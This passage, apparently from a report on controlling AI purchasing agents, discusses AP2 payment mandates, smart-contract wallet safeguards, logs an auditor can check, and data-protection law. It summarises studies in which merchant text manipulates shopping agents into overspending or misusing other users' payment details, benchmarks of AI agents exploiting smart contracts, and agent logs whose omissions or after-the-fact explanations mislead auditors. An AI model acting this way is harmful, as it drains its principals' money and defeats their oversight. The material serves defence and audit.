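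In simulations with a mock merchant, an ordinary verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the repeated or redirected payments. The new verifier stopped all of them and refused no legitimate ones. At 10,000 transactions a second, each check took about 3.8 milliseconds on average. The researchers also tested the two repairs separately and found both necessary, because a nonce alone doesn't stop someone from using a mandate first at the wrong merchant, and the hash alone doesn't prevent a second use at the right one.

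The increase from 0% to 100% is weak evidence of how often such failures happen, because the ordinary verifier had no way to detect them. The test is better evidence that the repair works quickly when many requests arrive at once. The test also assumes that agents can reach merchants only through the verifier.

Version 0.2 fixes much of the redirection problem by tying both closed mandates to one signed order. Its protection against repeated use of an open mandate is weaker. The agent must not use the mandate again until it has a signed rejection of its previous attempt, but a hijacked agent might ignore that rule. For this reason, AP2 suggests that ordinary code should guard the agent's key. Wallet providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. The company should ask its wallet provider whether it rejects them.

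### Threats before anyone signs

Aviv and colleagues, at Ben-Gurion University and Intuit, published a broader analysis of AP2 version 0.2 in August. They divided a purchase into five phases: setting up identities and keys, assembling the order, signing the mandates, checking and using them, and keeping the records. They defined five ways to deploy AP2, ranging from one shopping agent dealing with one merchant's agent to a marketplace.

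They listed 48 threats and scored each one separately for every deployment it applied to. Eight scored "High" in at least one deployment. The same protocol can therefore be riskier in one company's system than in another's, partly because AP2 lets developers decide which tools the agents use and whether the agents share those tools.

Many of the threats don't require a forged signature. Catalogue entries, tool results and messages from other agents influence an order before anyone signs it, and AP2's signatures don't cover them. An attacker who manipulates this material can get a valid mandate for a purchase the user didn't intend. The open mandate is also at risk because the agent drafts it. In the toner example, a manipulated agent could add an unnecessary product to the list, and the manager would have to notice it on the approval screen.

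The researchers built a test system for all five deployments and demonstrated attacks covering the eight high-risk threats, along with mitigations. They also built a scanner that identifies how a company has deployed AP2 and runs the relevant tests. Some tests check one component's settings, some check for inconsistencies between the companies involved, and some simulate attacks.

These results show that the failures are possible, but not how common they would be. The same team built the test system, the attacks, the mitigations and the scanner. The analysis also leaves out the card networks and issuers, whose fraud checks might stop some of the payments.

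### Valid signatures on a manipulated choice

Louck and colleagues measured how easily a merchant's text can influence a purchase. In their September study, the user, shopping agent and wallet provider were all honest, but a merchant could write anything in its product listings. They tested AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present, using the samples' default models, which are small Gemini Flash-Lite models.

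| Failure | Success rate | Effect of the proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up another user's payment methods | 90% | Blocked, with no false positives |
| The order differs from what the user saw | 56% | Blocked, with no false positives |
| The agent chooses a more expensive product from those displayed | 73.3% | The user has to confirm spending that they didn't authorise |

The repair, called A-VIP, ties each lookup of payment methods to the user's own session, so the agent can't name another account. It also compares every line of the order with the listing that the agent displayed, but it doesn't judge whether that listing is honest. These checks stop the first two failures because each failure leaves a mismatch that ordinary code can detect.

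When an agent chooses a more expensive product, there is no mismatch, because the product exists, the price is correct, and the order agrees with the listing. The merchant's text made a factual claim and gave the agent no command, so training a model to ignore commands from outsiders may not help. All seventeen Google models that the researchers tested failed this way, and the researchers found the same weakness in Google's consumer assistant. Of two models from other developers, one failed only 1.2% of the time. Louck and colleagues conclude that models can probably learn to resist, but that a buyer cannot reliably tell which ones do.

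Asking the user to confirm has a drawback that the researchers say disappears if the user states a budget. But the budget also determines which prices the software accepts. With a budget of $2,000, A-VIP would presumably let an agent choose cartridges for $1,800 even if the same ones were available for $1,200.

### Authority and intent

All the signatures on that $1,800 order would be valid. They would show that the manager authorised the agent to buy 12 acceptable cartridges from an approved supplier for at most $2,000, and that nobody altered the order afterwards. But nobody could tell from them whether the manager would have chosen supplier A after seeing all three prices.

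The same problem came up at the FIDO Alliance's Authenticate 2026 conference. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov is concerned about agents that can present a valid passkey even though nobody has verified their specific intent.

According to AP2's documentation, an agent may choose badly, but constraints keep the worst financial outcome "strictly bounded". The claim is reasonable if the company sets the constraints well. With a fair price of $1,200 and a limit of $2,000, a manipulated agent can overpay by at most $800 an order. Five such orders would use up the weekly cap and waste $4,000. A limit of $1,250 would reduce the maximum overpayment to $50 an order, but the agent couldn't buy anything if prices rose by 5%.

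The company could instead have the manager approve each final order. The manager might notice a high price, but the agent may have been misled about the alternatives, so the manager would have to check them independently. At the same conference, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST warned about "consent exhaustion", the careless approval that frequent requests can cause.

A third option is to write more of the manager's intent into the mandate. AP2 already requires suppliers to sign their orders, so the company could turn the earlier rule about the lowest of three signed quotes into a constraint. The wallet provider would need software to compare the quotes. The constraint would prevent the $600 overpayment if all three suppliers made offers, but not the purchase of poor cartridges.

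## Repairing, changing and stopping the enforcing code

Every limit in the supplier wallet depends on code that somebody wrote, and that code can contain mistakes. If the weekly cap has a bug, the network runs the bug along with everything else. The best-known example is The DAO, an investment fund that opened on Ethereum in April 2016. (DAO stands for decentralised autonomous organisation, a group that uses smart contracts to make decisions and hold its money.)

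### What The DAO's code allowed

More than 18,000 people put about 11.5 million ether, roughly a seventh of all ether at the time, into The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts. Their tokens let them vote on investments, and members who disagreed could leave with a share of the money. In June 2016, someone used the leaving procedure to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million. The code sent a departing member's ether before reducing that member's balance, so it could pay out the same balance several times.

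The members had meant each person to withdraw one share, once. But the fund's terms gave the code precedence over any description of it, and someone claiming to be the attacker argued in an anonymous letter that the withdrawals were therefore legitimate. Both sides agreed about what the code did, so studying it couldn't settle the dispute.

The contract had no quick way to recover the ether, but the leaving procedure had put the money into a new fund with the same code, which locked it for several weeks. That gave Ethereum's developers time to write a version of the network's software that moved the ether to a contract where token holders could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted this version in July. People who objected to altering the ledger kept running the old software, and their blockchain still exists as Ethereum Classic.

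A company that loses $50,000 through a faulty wallet can't expect thousands of strangers to alter the ledger for it, so it has to arrange a way to repair the contract before putting money in it.

### How well AI systems find faults

Finding a flaw like The DAO's used to take a skilled person. In a study for Anthropic and the research programme MATS, Xiao, Killian and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI agents can do it. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent gets a contract's source code, a local copy of the blockchain and 60 minutes. It succeeds if it gains at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's own currency. Ten models, each given eight tries per contract, together solved 207 of the 405.

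The models' training data may have included some of these attacks. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 (56%) of the contracts that were first attacked after that data ended, taking up to $4.6 million in simulation. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that money, so the total gives little indication of how much could be taken from a typical contract.

Every contract in the benchmark was known to be faulty, so the researchers also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, which yielded $3,694 when exploited in simulation. The GPT-5 run cost $3,476, or about $1.22 a contract. An attacker would barely have made a profit, but a company could have its own wallet scanned at the same price. A clean result would be weak evidence that the wallet is safe, since the agent might have missed something. The researchers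 couldn't find a way to contact the developer of one of the two flawed contracts, and four days after the agent's discovery an attacker took about $1,000 through the same flaw.

EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, also tests whether agents can find and repair flaws. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), the benchmark uses 117 flaws from 40 audits. The detection task gives the agent credit for each flaw that human auditors had found. The patching task requires a repair that stops the attack without breaking the contract's normal functions. The exploitation task requires the agent to take the contract's funds on an isolated blockchain. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploitation, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*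 reported that the best scores at launch were 45.6% on detection and 41.5% on patching.

These scores don't show that attacking is easier than finding flaws, because the two tasks used different sets of flaws. The security company Cantina counts 120 flaws in the launch version's detection set but only 24 in its exploitation set. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the data and found at least four "high severity" flaws that nobody could exploit in practice.

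*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on 22 real attacks that happened after the models' release. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but all 110 attempts at a complete attack failed. Two months later, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had exploited all 12 contracts in an updated SCONE-bench, taking $35 million in simulation. The real attacks on those contracts also became public after the models' training data ended.

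Part of the difference is probably due to the newer model, but the tests also differed. Mythos Preview had eight tries at each contract, and the original SCONE-bench gave agents a million units of currency to start with, whereas Peng and colleagues made them obtain the tokens they needed. Twelve contracts are a small sample, and Anthropic was testing its own model. Even so, a company writing a wallet now should assume that attackers can use a model at least this capable.

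AI agents are worse at repairing smart contracts than at finding or exploiting their flaws. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) built tests from 541 real attacks. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 scored 37.5% on detection, 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on patching. A repair counted only if the original attack failed and earlier legitimate transactions still worked. GPT-5.5's repairs stopped the attack in 47.9% of cases, but about half of those repairs also broke legitimate transactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs stopped the attack in 98.9% of cases but preserved legitimate transactions in only 1.1% of cases.

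Better models have also led to many more bug reports. Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, writes that the platform HackenProof received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in the previous December. Many reports are invalid or duplicates, so a valid one can wait for review while an attacker finds the same flaw.

### Contracts that can change and contracts that can't

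A contract's code normally can't be changed once it is on the blockchain. This stops a thief with the company's keys from rewriting it, but also stops the company from fixing it. Only 153 of the 541 exploited contracts in CyberChainBench were designed to let their owners replace the code.

That design splits the contract in two. A proxy has a permanent address, holds the money, and runs the code of a second contract, whose address it stores. Whoever has the upgrade key can change the stored address, and the proxy then runs the new code with the same money.

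Whoever holds the upgrade key can therefore remove every rule at once. A thief with the key could install new code that drops both caps and pays anyone, then take the whole balance. However carefully the company tested the caps, they protect the balance only while the key is safe.

Whether the company should accept that risk depends on whom the contract has to bind. The supplier wallet holds the company's own money and has to bind only the agent. An escrow contract between the company and supplier A has to bind the company too, because supplier A relies on the company being unable to take the money back. If the company alone had the upgrade key, it could change the contract and take the money back, so the escrow would protect supplier A no better than a promise to pay.

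The company could also avoid upgrades by deploying a wallet whose code can't be changed, with a function that sends the entire balance to a fixed company address. If somebody reported a bug, the company would empty the wallet and deploy a corrected one. A thief who called this function could only send the money back to the company. The company would have to set up the agent's permissions again after each repair, and it couldn't fix a bug in the emptying function itself. For a wallet with only a few rules, this approach is probably better than an upgrade key.

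### Approvals, delays, pauses and expiry dates

If the company does want upgrades, it can require two of three officers to approve each one. If each officer independently has a 5% chance of having their key stolen in a given year, the chance that at least two keys are stolen that year is about 0.7%. However, requiring two approvals can delay an upgrade. If each officer is unreachable 20% of the time, also independently, the company can't reach two of them about 10% of the time.

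The chances aren't independent if all the officers rely on the same software. On 29 October 2026, an attacker made unauthorised withdrawals from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, in a breach that affected about $6.3 billion in assets. The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reports that the attack seems to have started from an engineer's laptop. According to a security specialist it quotes, no keys leaked, but Binance's own systems signed the withdrawals. Three officers who approved whatever one compromised program displayed would offer little more protection than one officer. Each officer should decode the proposed change on a separate device.

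Voting by token holders is another form of multi-party approval, but people can buy votes. In 2022, one member of Build Finance DAO acquired enough votes to take control of the group's tokens through a proposal, and then sold the group's assets.

A time delay, or timelock, requires a wait between announcing a change to the contract and making it. With a 48-hour delay, the company could notice an upgrade it hadn't authorised and cancel it or empty the wallet, but only if someone is watching. A genuine repair also has to wait, and its published code may show attackers where the bug is. The company can limit these problems by delaying only changes that give the agent more power. Lowering a cap or removing a supplier could then take effect at once.

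An emergency pause makes every transfer revert until someone lifts it, which gives the company time to prepare a repair. A pause can't recover money that has already left, and it stops legitimate payments too. Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals after its breach, so customers unconnected to the attack couldn't access their money.

The pause key should only be able to pause the wallet. Ng quotes Mike Blank of the blockchain company R3, who expects the important difference between systems to be whether a stolen key can drain everything or only halt operations. Because this key can't move money, the company can give it to more people. If any one of the three officers can pause the wallet, the chance that nobody is available falls to 0.8%. A monitoring program could also hold the key and react within seconds, though it would raise some false alarms. Lifting the pause should require two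 officers, because otherwise a thief with one officer's key could restart an agent that had been stopped to protect the company.

An expiry date stops the agent's session key from working after 30 days, even if nobody has noticed a problem or the company has forgotten about the key. But payments also stop if the company forgets to renew it. The money stays in the wallet after the key expires, because a contract runs only when someone calls it. Any bug that bypasses the session key would still expose that balance, so the company should withdraw it.

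### Proving that the contract follows its rules

Testing checks a contract on the inputs someone chose to try. Formal verification proves mathematically that the code has a stated property for every input and every order of calls, whereas Ghosh's guard checks one transaction at a time.

A simplified version of The DAO shows how this works. Let *E* be the ether that the contract holds and *bᵢ* the balance that member *i* may still withdraw. The contract should always be able to pay everyone:

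Σ bᵢ ≤ E.

A verification tool checks that this holds at the start and that no function can break it, either when the function finishes or when it passes control to someone else's contract. Suppose the balances add up to 100 and *E* is 100. If a function sends 10 ether before it reduces the member's balance, *E* is 90 while the balances still add up to 100, so the proof fails at the step that caused the loss.

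But the proof covers only the property that the company's developers wrote down, which may not be what the company meant. Suppose they write that the total paid since Monday midnight never exceeds $10,000. The tool could correctly prove this of the wallet that resets its total every Monday, even though that wallet can pay out $20,000 in 20 minutes. The tool could not prove that the same wallet obeys the rolling seven-day limit that the company wanted. A proof also doesn't cover rules that nobody wrote down. If the developers proved both caps but stated no property about who may edit the list of suppliers, a wallet that let anyone edit it would pass.

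Some tools save developers work by inferring properties from a contract's code or past behaviour, and *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026) evaluates how well different LLMs write them. But a property inferred from faulty code may describe the fault. If a tool inferred from the Monday counter that spending restarts each week, it would propose that mistaken rule, and the proof would succeed. As with a translated policy, someone who knows what the company intended has to check the properties.

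The proof also depends on assumptions about other contracts, such as the stablecoin's, and it applies to one version of the code. After an upgrade, the company needs a new proof. A 48-hour timelock would give an independent reviewer time to check it.

### The EU's rules for stopping smart contracts

Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires some of these powers in smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the requirements as robust access controls, an archive of the transactions and code, a way to terminate or interrupt the contract safely, and consistency with the data-sharing agreement. The contract needs internal functions that can stop or reset it, so a permanent contract without them wouldn't comply.

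According to the text of Article 36 reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, the duties fall on the vendor of the smart contract or, if there is no vendor, on anyone whose business involves deploying such contracts for others. The article probably doesn't cover the supplier wallet, because the wallet pays for goods and the company runs it for itself. It might well cover a firm that sold contracts for exchanging data between agents.

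The European Commission has proposed deleting Article 36 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Frankfurt School (2026) supports the deletion and calls the provision impracticable. The deletion had not become law by late May 2026, and the article's duties apply until a repeal takes effect. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft dated 29 May, shows that member states were still negotiating the part of the package on data. EU leaders have asked for agreement on all the pending packages before the end of 2026.

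This proposal is separate from the AI Omnibus, which amends the AI Act and does not change Article 36. Euronews (2026) reported that negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI Omnibus in May.

### A stopping test for the supplier wallet

Article 36 requires a way to stop a contract but sets no time limit for using it. The company should set its own limit and test it by asking who can stop the wallet, how quickly, and what happens to payments already under way.

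Any of the three officers or the monitoring program can pause the wallet described here, and two officers can lift the pause. The company should also check who else can stop it. The stablecoin's issuer can usually freeze an address, and if the wallet needs a provider's signature, the provider can stop payments by refusing to sign.

The speed of a pause should be measured from the first warning to the first refused payment, including the time an officer takes to read the warning, find the key and get the pause onto the blockchain. Even if this takes 25 minutes, working caps limit a hijacked agent to $10,000 that week, though it could spend whatever remains of that allowance in the first minute. If the bug is in the caps, an attacker could take the whole balance in one transaction, before anyone receives a warning.

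The company can limit that loss by keeping less money in the wallet. Xiao and colleagues found that an attacker's revenue depended mainly on how much the contract held, not on how complex its code was. If the company deposited $10,000 each week instead of $50,000 at the start, a bug that defeated every rule would cost it at most $10,000 at a time.

What happens to a payment depends on how far it has got when the pause takes effect.

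| State of the payment | Effect of the pause | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has signed it, but nobody has submitted it | It fails for now, but could succeed after the pause ends | Revoke the session key or cancel the nonce before lifting the pause |
| It is waiting to enter the same block as the pause | It succeeds only if the network runs it before the pause | Check the ledger before paying again |
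| The network has settled it | None | Ask the supplier to return it, or the issuer to freeze it |
| The supplier has delivered, but the agent hasn't paid | The wallet can't pay, but the company still owes the money | Have two officers pay from another account |

Pausing the wallet also wouldn't stop withdrawals under a token allowance, which is permission for another address to withdraw the wallet's stablecoins. These withdrawals run through the stablecoin's contract and never reach the wallet's code. The session key in the example can't grant an allowance because it can call only the transfer function, but an officer with the owner's key could have granted one.

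The company can run the test with $1. The agent signs a payment to supplier A but doesn't submit it. An officer pauses the wallet, and the agent then submits the payment, which should fail. The officers revoke the session key, lift the pause and submit the same payment again. If the dollar arrives, the company has only postponed the agent's payments.

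## Keeping records that an auditor can use

An officer who pauses the wallet will want to know what the agent did beforehand, and an auditor may want to know the same a year later. The blockchain records every payment that left the wallet, but not the quotes the agent rejected, the emails it sent or the reasons it gave. It also keeps little about refused payments, because a revert undoes anything the contract had recorded about them. The company therefore needs its own log, and the auditor needs a way to detect changes to it.

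### A log with four entries

Suppose the software that holds the session key writes an entry for each payment the agent requests.

| Entry | Day | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | $1,800 to supplier A | Paid |
| 2 | Tuesday | $2,400 to supplier B | Refused |
| 3 | Wednesday | $1,200 to supplier B | Paid |
| 4 | Thursday | $900 to supplier C | Paid |

Each entry also contains the policy's hash, the agent's signature and the hash of the previous entry. If eᵢ is the rest of entry *i* and H is the hash function, the entry's own hash is

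hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁),

where h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose that in December somebody changes the $2,400 in entry 2 to $1,400, to hide the agent's attempt to exceed its cap. The auditor recomputes h₂ and gets a different value from the one in entry 3.

A person who controls the whole log and its signing keys could get around this by recomputing every later hash and signing the entries again. To prevent that, the company periodically puts a summary of the log, called a Merkle root, where it can't change it. It hashes the entries' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results together:

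m₁ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), m₂ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), root = H(m₁ ‖ m₂).

If the company posted the root on-chain on Thursday night, the altered log would produce a different root in December. Posting h₄ alone would also expose the change, because h₄ depends on every earlier entry. But the Merkle root lets the company prove one entry without showing the others. Supplier B needs only entry 3, h₄ and m₁ to recompute the root. In a log of a million entries, it would need about 20 hashes.

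An entry is protected only once the company posts the root that covers it, so if the company posts roots daily, someone has up to a day to rewrite an entry undetected. An earlier draft of ERC-8196 on Ethereum's website requires the hash chain and suggests posting roots to the ERC-8004 Validation Registry. That registry isn't yet on the main network, so the company would need another contract to hold the roots.

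### What the log can establish

If the hashes match, nobody has changed the entries since the company posted the root. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so the auditor also knows the order in which the software wrote them. The times in the entries come from the software's own clock and could be wrong, but the software must have written the entries before the block that contains the root. If an entry includes the hash of a recent block, the software must have written it after that block.

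The policy's hash identifies the exact version that the software cited, as in AgentBound's receipts. To find out whether that version was in force, the auditor can check when the owner registered and revoked it on-chain. The signature identifies the key that signed the entry, but not who used the key.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) treats a hash on a blockchain as proof only that a record existed and that nobody has altered it. Like the signature on an oracle's report, the hash doesn't show that the recorded facts were true.

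### Actions that nobody recorded

Suppose that on Wednesday the agent also emailed supplier B's confidential prices to supplier C, and the software didn't log it. The four existing entries would still match the root. Numbering the entries wouldn't reveal the omission, because the software numbers only the entries it writes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains, Merkle roots and a blockchain in one system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

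Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that better cryptography can't fix this. Suppose two versions of the week, one with the email and one without, leave identical logs, but the agent broke a rule in only one of them. An audit based only on the log must reach the same verdict on both, so either "the agent broke a rule" or "the agent broke no rule" would be wrong for one of them. The only reliable verdict is that the log doesn't contain enough information to decide. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the root don't help, because they would also be identical in both weeks.

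The auditor needs a second record that the agent and the team running it don't control. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

For payments, the blockchain is the second record. In the ERC-8196 draft, the wallet publishes an event for each completed action, with an identifier for the matching log entry. The auditor can compare the blockchain with the log to find payments that were left out and entries falsely marked "paid". For emails, the company could use the records of a mail gateway that a different team runs, provided that every email passes through it.

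Zhao also recommends agreeing on the exact claim before anyone examines the records. The company should replace "our agent follows its policy" with something like "every stablecoin payment from this wallet in March complied with version 3 of the policy". It should name the records that would settle the claim, who writes each one, and how the auditor will decide. One proven violation contradicts the claim, but supporting the claim requires evidence about every payment. If a necessary record is missing, the auditor gives a verdict of "undecidable" and identifies the missing record.

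In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the separate server that issues approvals has a complete log with no matching approval, which contradicts the claim. For another email, the firm lost the server's log while moving its storage. The auditor can't tell whether a person approved that email, so it would be a mistake to treat the lost log as proof of a violation. Zhao has not yet tested the method.

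### When documents don't explain a decision

The agent might add a note to entry 3 that it chose supplier B because B's quote was the lowest. The log can prove that the agent wrote this, but not that the price caused the choice. The agent might instead have responded to persuasive text in supplier B's listing and then produced a plausible reason.

The company could test the explanation by repeating the task with supplier B's price raised above another supplier's quote. If the agent still chose B, the stated reason would be doubtful. But the company would need the original model and inputs, which it may no longer have.

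Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, calls the shortfall between the evidence needed to justify a decision and the evidence kept the "Verifiability Gap":

gap = max(0, verification required − verification available).

How much evidence is needed depends on the decision and on who is asking. A bank needs more evidence if its agent refuses loans than if the agent only summarises applications for an employee. Han treats the value of an explanation as the share of relevant steps recorded, multiplied by how faithfully the records reflect what caused the decision. If the records don't reflect the cause at all, adding more of them leaves the value at zero.

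Han derives seven propositions from this idea and says that four studies test the mechanisms behind three of them.

| Proposition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| P1: The evidence a firm keeps limits how much authority it can defensibly delegate | Conjecture |
| P2: Firms that can't trust explanations must rely more on limits to actions | Conjecture |
| P3: Keeping full evidence costs speed and flexibility | Conjecture |
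| P4: Past decisions become harder to reproduce when systems change, not simply as time passes | Tested with model updates |
| P5: More documents don't help if they don't reflect the real decision process | Partly tested; no study measured the faithfulness of an LLM's explanations |
| P6: One missing record between agents can prevent a full reconstruction | Partly tested within single systems, not between firms |
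| P7: An update at a shared provider can cause audit failures at many firms at once | Conjecture |

For P7, Han offers evidence of shared dependence. In US mortgage data from six states, two systems evaluated between 77.7% and 90.0% of automated credit decisions each year. But the data don't show whether lenders could reproduce old decisions, or whether any update caused audits to fail.

P2 resembles the argument for smart-contract limits, which is that a $2,000 cap works whether or not the agent's explanation is honest. Nobody has yet tested whether firms rely more on such caps when their agents' explanations are less trustworthy.

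### Repeating a decision after an update

The clearest evidence for P4 comes from a statistical credit model, not an LLM. Han fitted the model to 5,808 past records, then refitted it to 7,745 without changing its code or decision thresholds. The two versions were almost equally accurate overall, but they made different decisions on 23 of 1,937 other records.

One applicant scored 0.5580 under the old version and 0.5488 under the new one, just below the 0.55 threshold for refusal. The old version refused the application, while the new one referred it to a person. Each version gave the same answer every time. An auditor with only the new version couldn't reproduce the refusal, and the new version's explanation wouldn't apply to it. Because Han had kept the old version, he could also test its stated reasons. Changing any one of three factors turned the refusal into a referral, as those reasons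 implied.

Han found similar changes in a model that a company can't store. He ran 32 invented financial cases on four releases of Claude Opus over 185 days. The second release matched the first on every case, judged by its most common answer in three tries. Agreement then fell to 29 of 32, and the third and fourth releases changed decisions on different cases. All the new decisions were more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy". They may have been better, but an auditor still couldn't have reproduced the old ones.

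The settings used to repeat a run can also become unavailable. Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that set its temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a different decision in one of 320 runs even with a fixed release and the temperature at zero. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that fixing the release and temperature doesn't guarantee identical results.

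Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, attributes such differences partly to providers processing many requests together, which can change how the computer rounds its arithmetic. Providers may also update the surrounding software without telling customers.

The arrangement of agents matters as well. In another of Han's tests, a single agent and a chain of ten agents used the same model, and each setup repeated its own decisions perfectly. Yet they agreed with each other on only 16 of 32 cases. Adapted to the supplier example, the records to keep are:

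- the exact model release, and a copy of the model if the company runs it itself;
- the prompts, the arrangement of agents and the messages between them;
- the quotes, emails and oracle reports that the agents received;
- the temperature and random seed (the number that starts a random sequence), where the provider allows them;
- the policy and the enforcing code, with the dates on which each version was in force.

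If a provider won't release an old model, Han suggests delegating less authority or running a model locally. An auditor could still rerun the wallet's fixed checks years later and confirm that a payment was within its limits, but couldn't find out why the agent chose supplier B.

Perfect repetition also doesn't show that a system makes good decisions. In one of Han's tests, a small model repeated all 32 of its credit decisions exactly, because it approved everyone, including 12 applicants whom the earlier credit model had refused.

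### Claims that an auditor can recheck

Kadaboina's Pramāṇa, named after a Sanskrit term for a means of valid knowledge, is a format for recording an agent's claims so that somebody else can check them. It divides claims into four types. In the supplier example, they might look like this:

| Type | Claim | How to recheck it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Supplier B quoted $1,200 | Fetch the quote and compare the amount |
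| Citation | The policy requires the lowest of three quotes | Fetch the policy and find the quoted sentence |
| Inference | Supplier B wins under that rule | Apply the rule to the three quotes again |
| Analogy | This order resembles last month's | Calculate the similarity again |

Each check returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". The record includes a hash of the source, so the auditor can detect later changes. A citation fails if its source has changed, so the company should keep a copy of anything that might change, such as an online price list.

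Measurement and citation checks give the same result every time if the source stays the same, but inference and analogy checks do so only when ordinary code performs them. If an LLM performs them, the record keeps the LLM's input and answer, but a second run may give a different answer, as with an AI judge. Pramāṇa also lets an agent record an analogy without a similarity score. Without a score, "verified" means only that the calculation ran, so Kadaboina advises regulated firms to require one.

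The format doesn't show that a source is honest or that a decision is wise. If supplier B posts a false delivery record on its own website, the agent can cite it accurately and the claim will pass.

Kadaboina used a model checker, a program that explores every state a formal description can reach, to test the rules for handling claims. These rules require that:

- the agent issues each claim at most once;
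- each claim gets at most one final verification result;
- the log includes every final result, every decision to withhold a claim and every disclosure;
- the principal sees a claim only if the log shows that the agent issued it and somebody verified it;
- the agent never both withholds a claim and shows it to the principal.

The checker found no violations among 38,563 distinct states in three small models, which contained at most two claims and six log entries. A larger run with three claims covered more than 166 million states without a violation before it ran out of computing power. There is no general proof that covers systems of every size.

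The model checking also doesn't show that the verification code works correctly, though the Python version passes 84 separate tests. The rule about the log covers only claims the agent issued, so if the agent never made a claim about the email to supplier C, Pramāṇa would have nothing to check.

### Personal data on a permanent ledger

If supplier C is a sole trader, records of its payments are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. The trader can ask the company to correct wrong data and, in some circumstances, to erase data. The company can do this in its own files, but it can't remove an entry from a public blockchain.

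The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, adopted final guidance on this conflict in July 2026. According to its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), a company can't excuse a breach of the GDPR by saying that compliance is technically impossible. A note by the law firm Slaughter and May, *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, reports few changes from the April 2025 draft.

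The European Data Protection Board strongly discourages putting readable personal data on a blockchain. It considers encrypted data personal too, and points out that somebody may eventually break the encryption on a permanent ledger. A plain hash is also easy to reverse by guessing when there are few possible inputs. With three suppliers and any amount up to $2,000 in cents, there are only 600,000 combinations, which a computer could hash almost instantly to find the match.

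Adding a long secret random number, called a salt, before hashing prevents this guessing. The EDPB still treats the salted hash as personal data, but says deleting the salt should make it impossible to link the hash to the original, provided the salt hasn't leaked and nobody breaks the algorithm.

A commitment like the one in Gopalakrishna's system can give stronger protection. For every possible amount, there is a random number that would produce the same published commitment. Once the company deletes the real amount and its random number, nobody can recover the amount from the commitment, even with unlimited computing power.

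The company could therefore put a commitment to the trader's details in each log entry, store the details and the random number separately, and post only the Merkle root on-chain. To erase the details later, it would delete them and the random number. Every hash in the log would still match, but the auditor could no longer see whom the entry concerned. But the company must keep the details for as long as the law requires. Under EU anti-money-laundering rules, for instance, covered firms must keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends.

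The company could correct a mistake by adding an entry that cancels the earlier one, which the EDPB accepts in some cases. If a smart contract makes an automated decision covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, the trader must also be able to contest the decision and obtain human intervention, even after the contract has run.

These measures protect the log but not the payment, because the stablecoin's ledger publishes the trader's address and the amount. The company could delete its own record of who owns the address, but an exchange or another customer might still know who does. The EDPB says a company should use a public blockchain only if at least one of its purposes requires public access. Otherwise, the board prefers permissioned blockchains, where an authority decides who may take part. The EDPB (2026) report on the public consultation mentions complaints that the guidelines "ban public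 blockchains", but the board kept its preference because permissioned chains make it easier to assign responsibility.

However, a permissioned chain can weaken the log as evidence. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out that an operator that runs its own append-only log still has to be trusted. If the company controlled every computer on the chain, it could rewrite the old roots along with the log. The company could avoid both problems without a blockchain by sending each night's root to its auditor or an independent timestamping service. Payments to sole traders are harder to move off the public ledger, because the smart contract can enforce its caps only on money it holds there.

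## Comparing enforced limits with regulation and audit

If an auditor finds in December that an agent wrongly paid a supplier $1,800 in March, the supplier has had the money for nine months. A limit in the agent's wallet can block a payment before it is made, but it stops only the kinds of mistakes that somebody foresaw. Regulated industries combine ex ante rules, which people must satisfy before they act, with ex post audits, which examine actions afterwards. Lawsuits address some of the remaining harm. The experience of these industries offers evidence on which mistakes by agents to prevent with limits and which to leave to audits or lawsuits.

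### Requiring care in advance or paying damages afterwards

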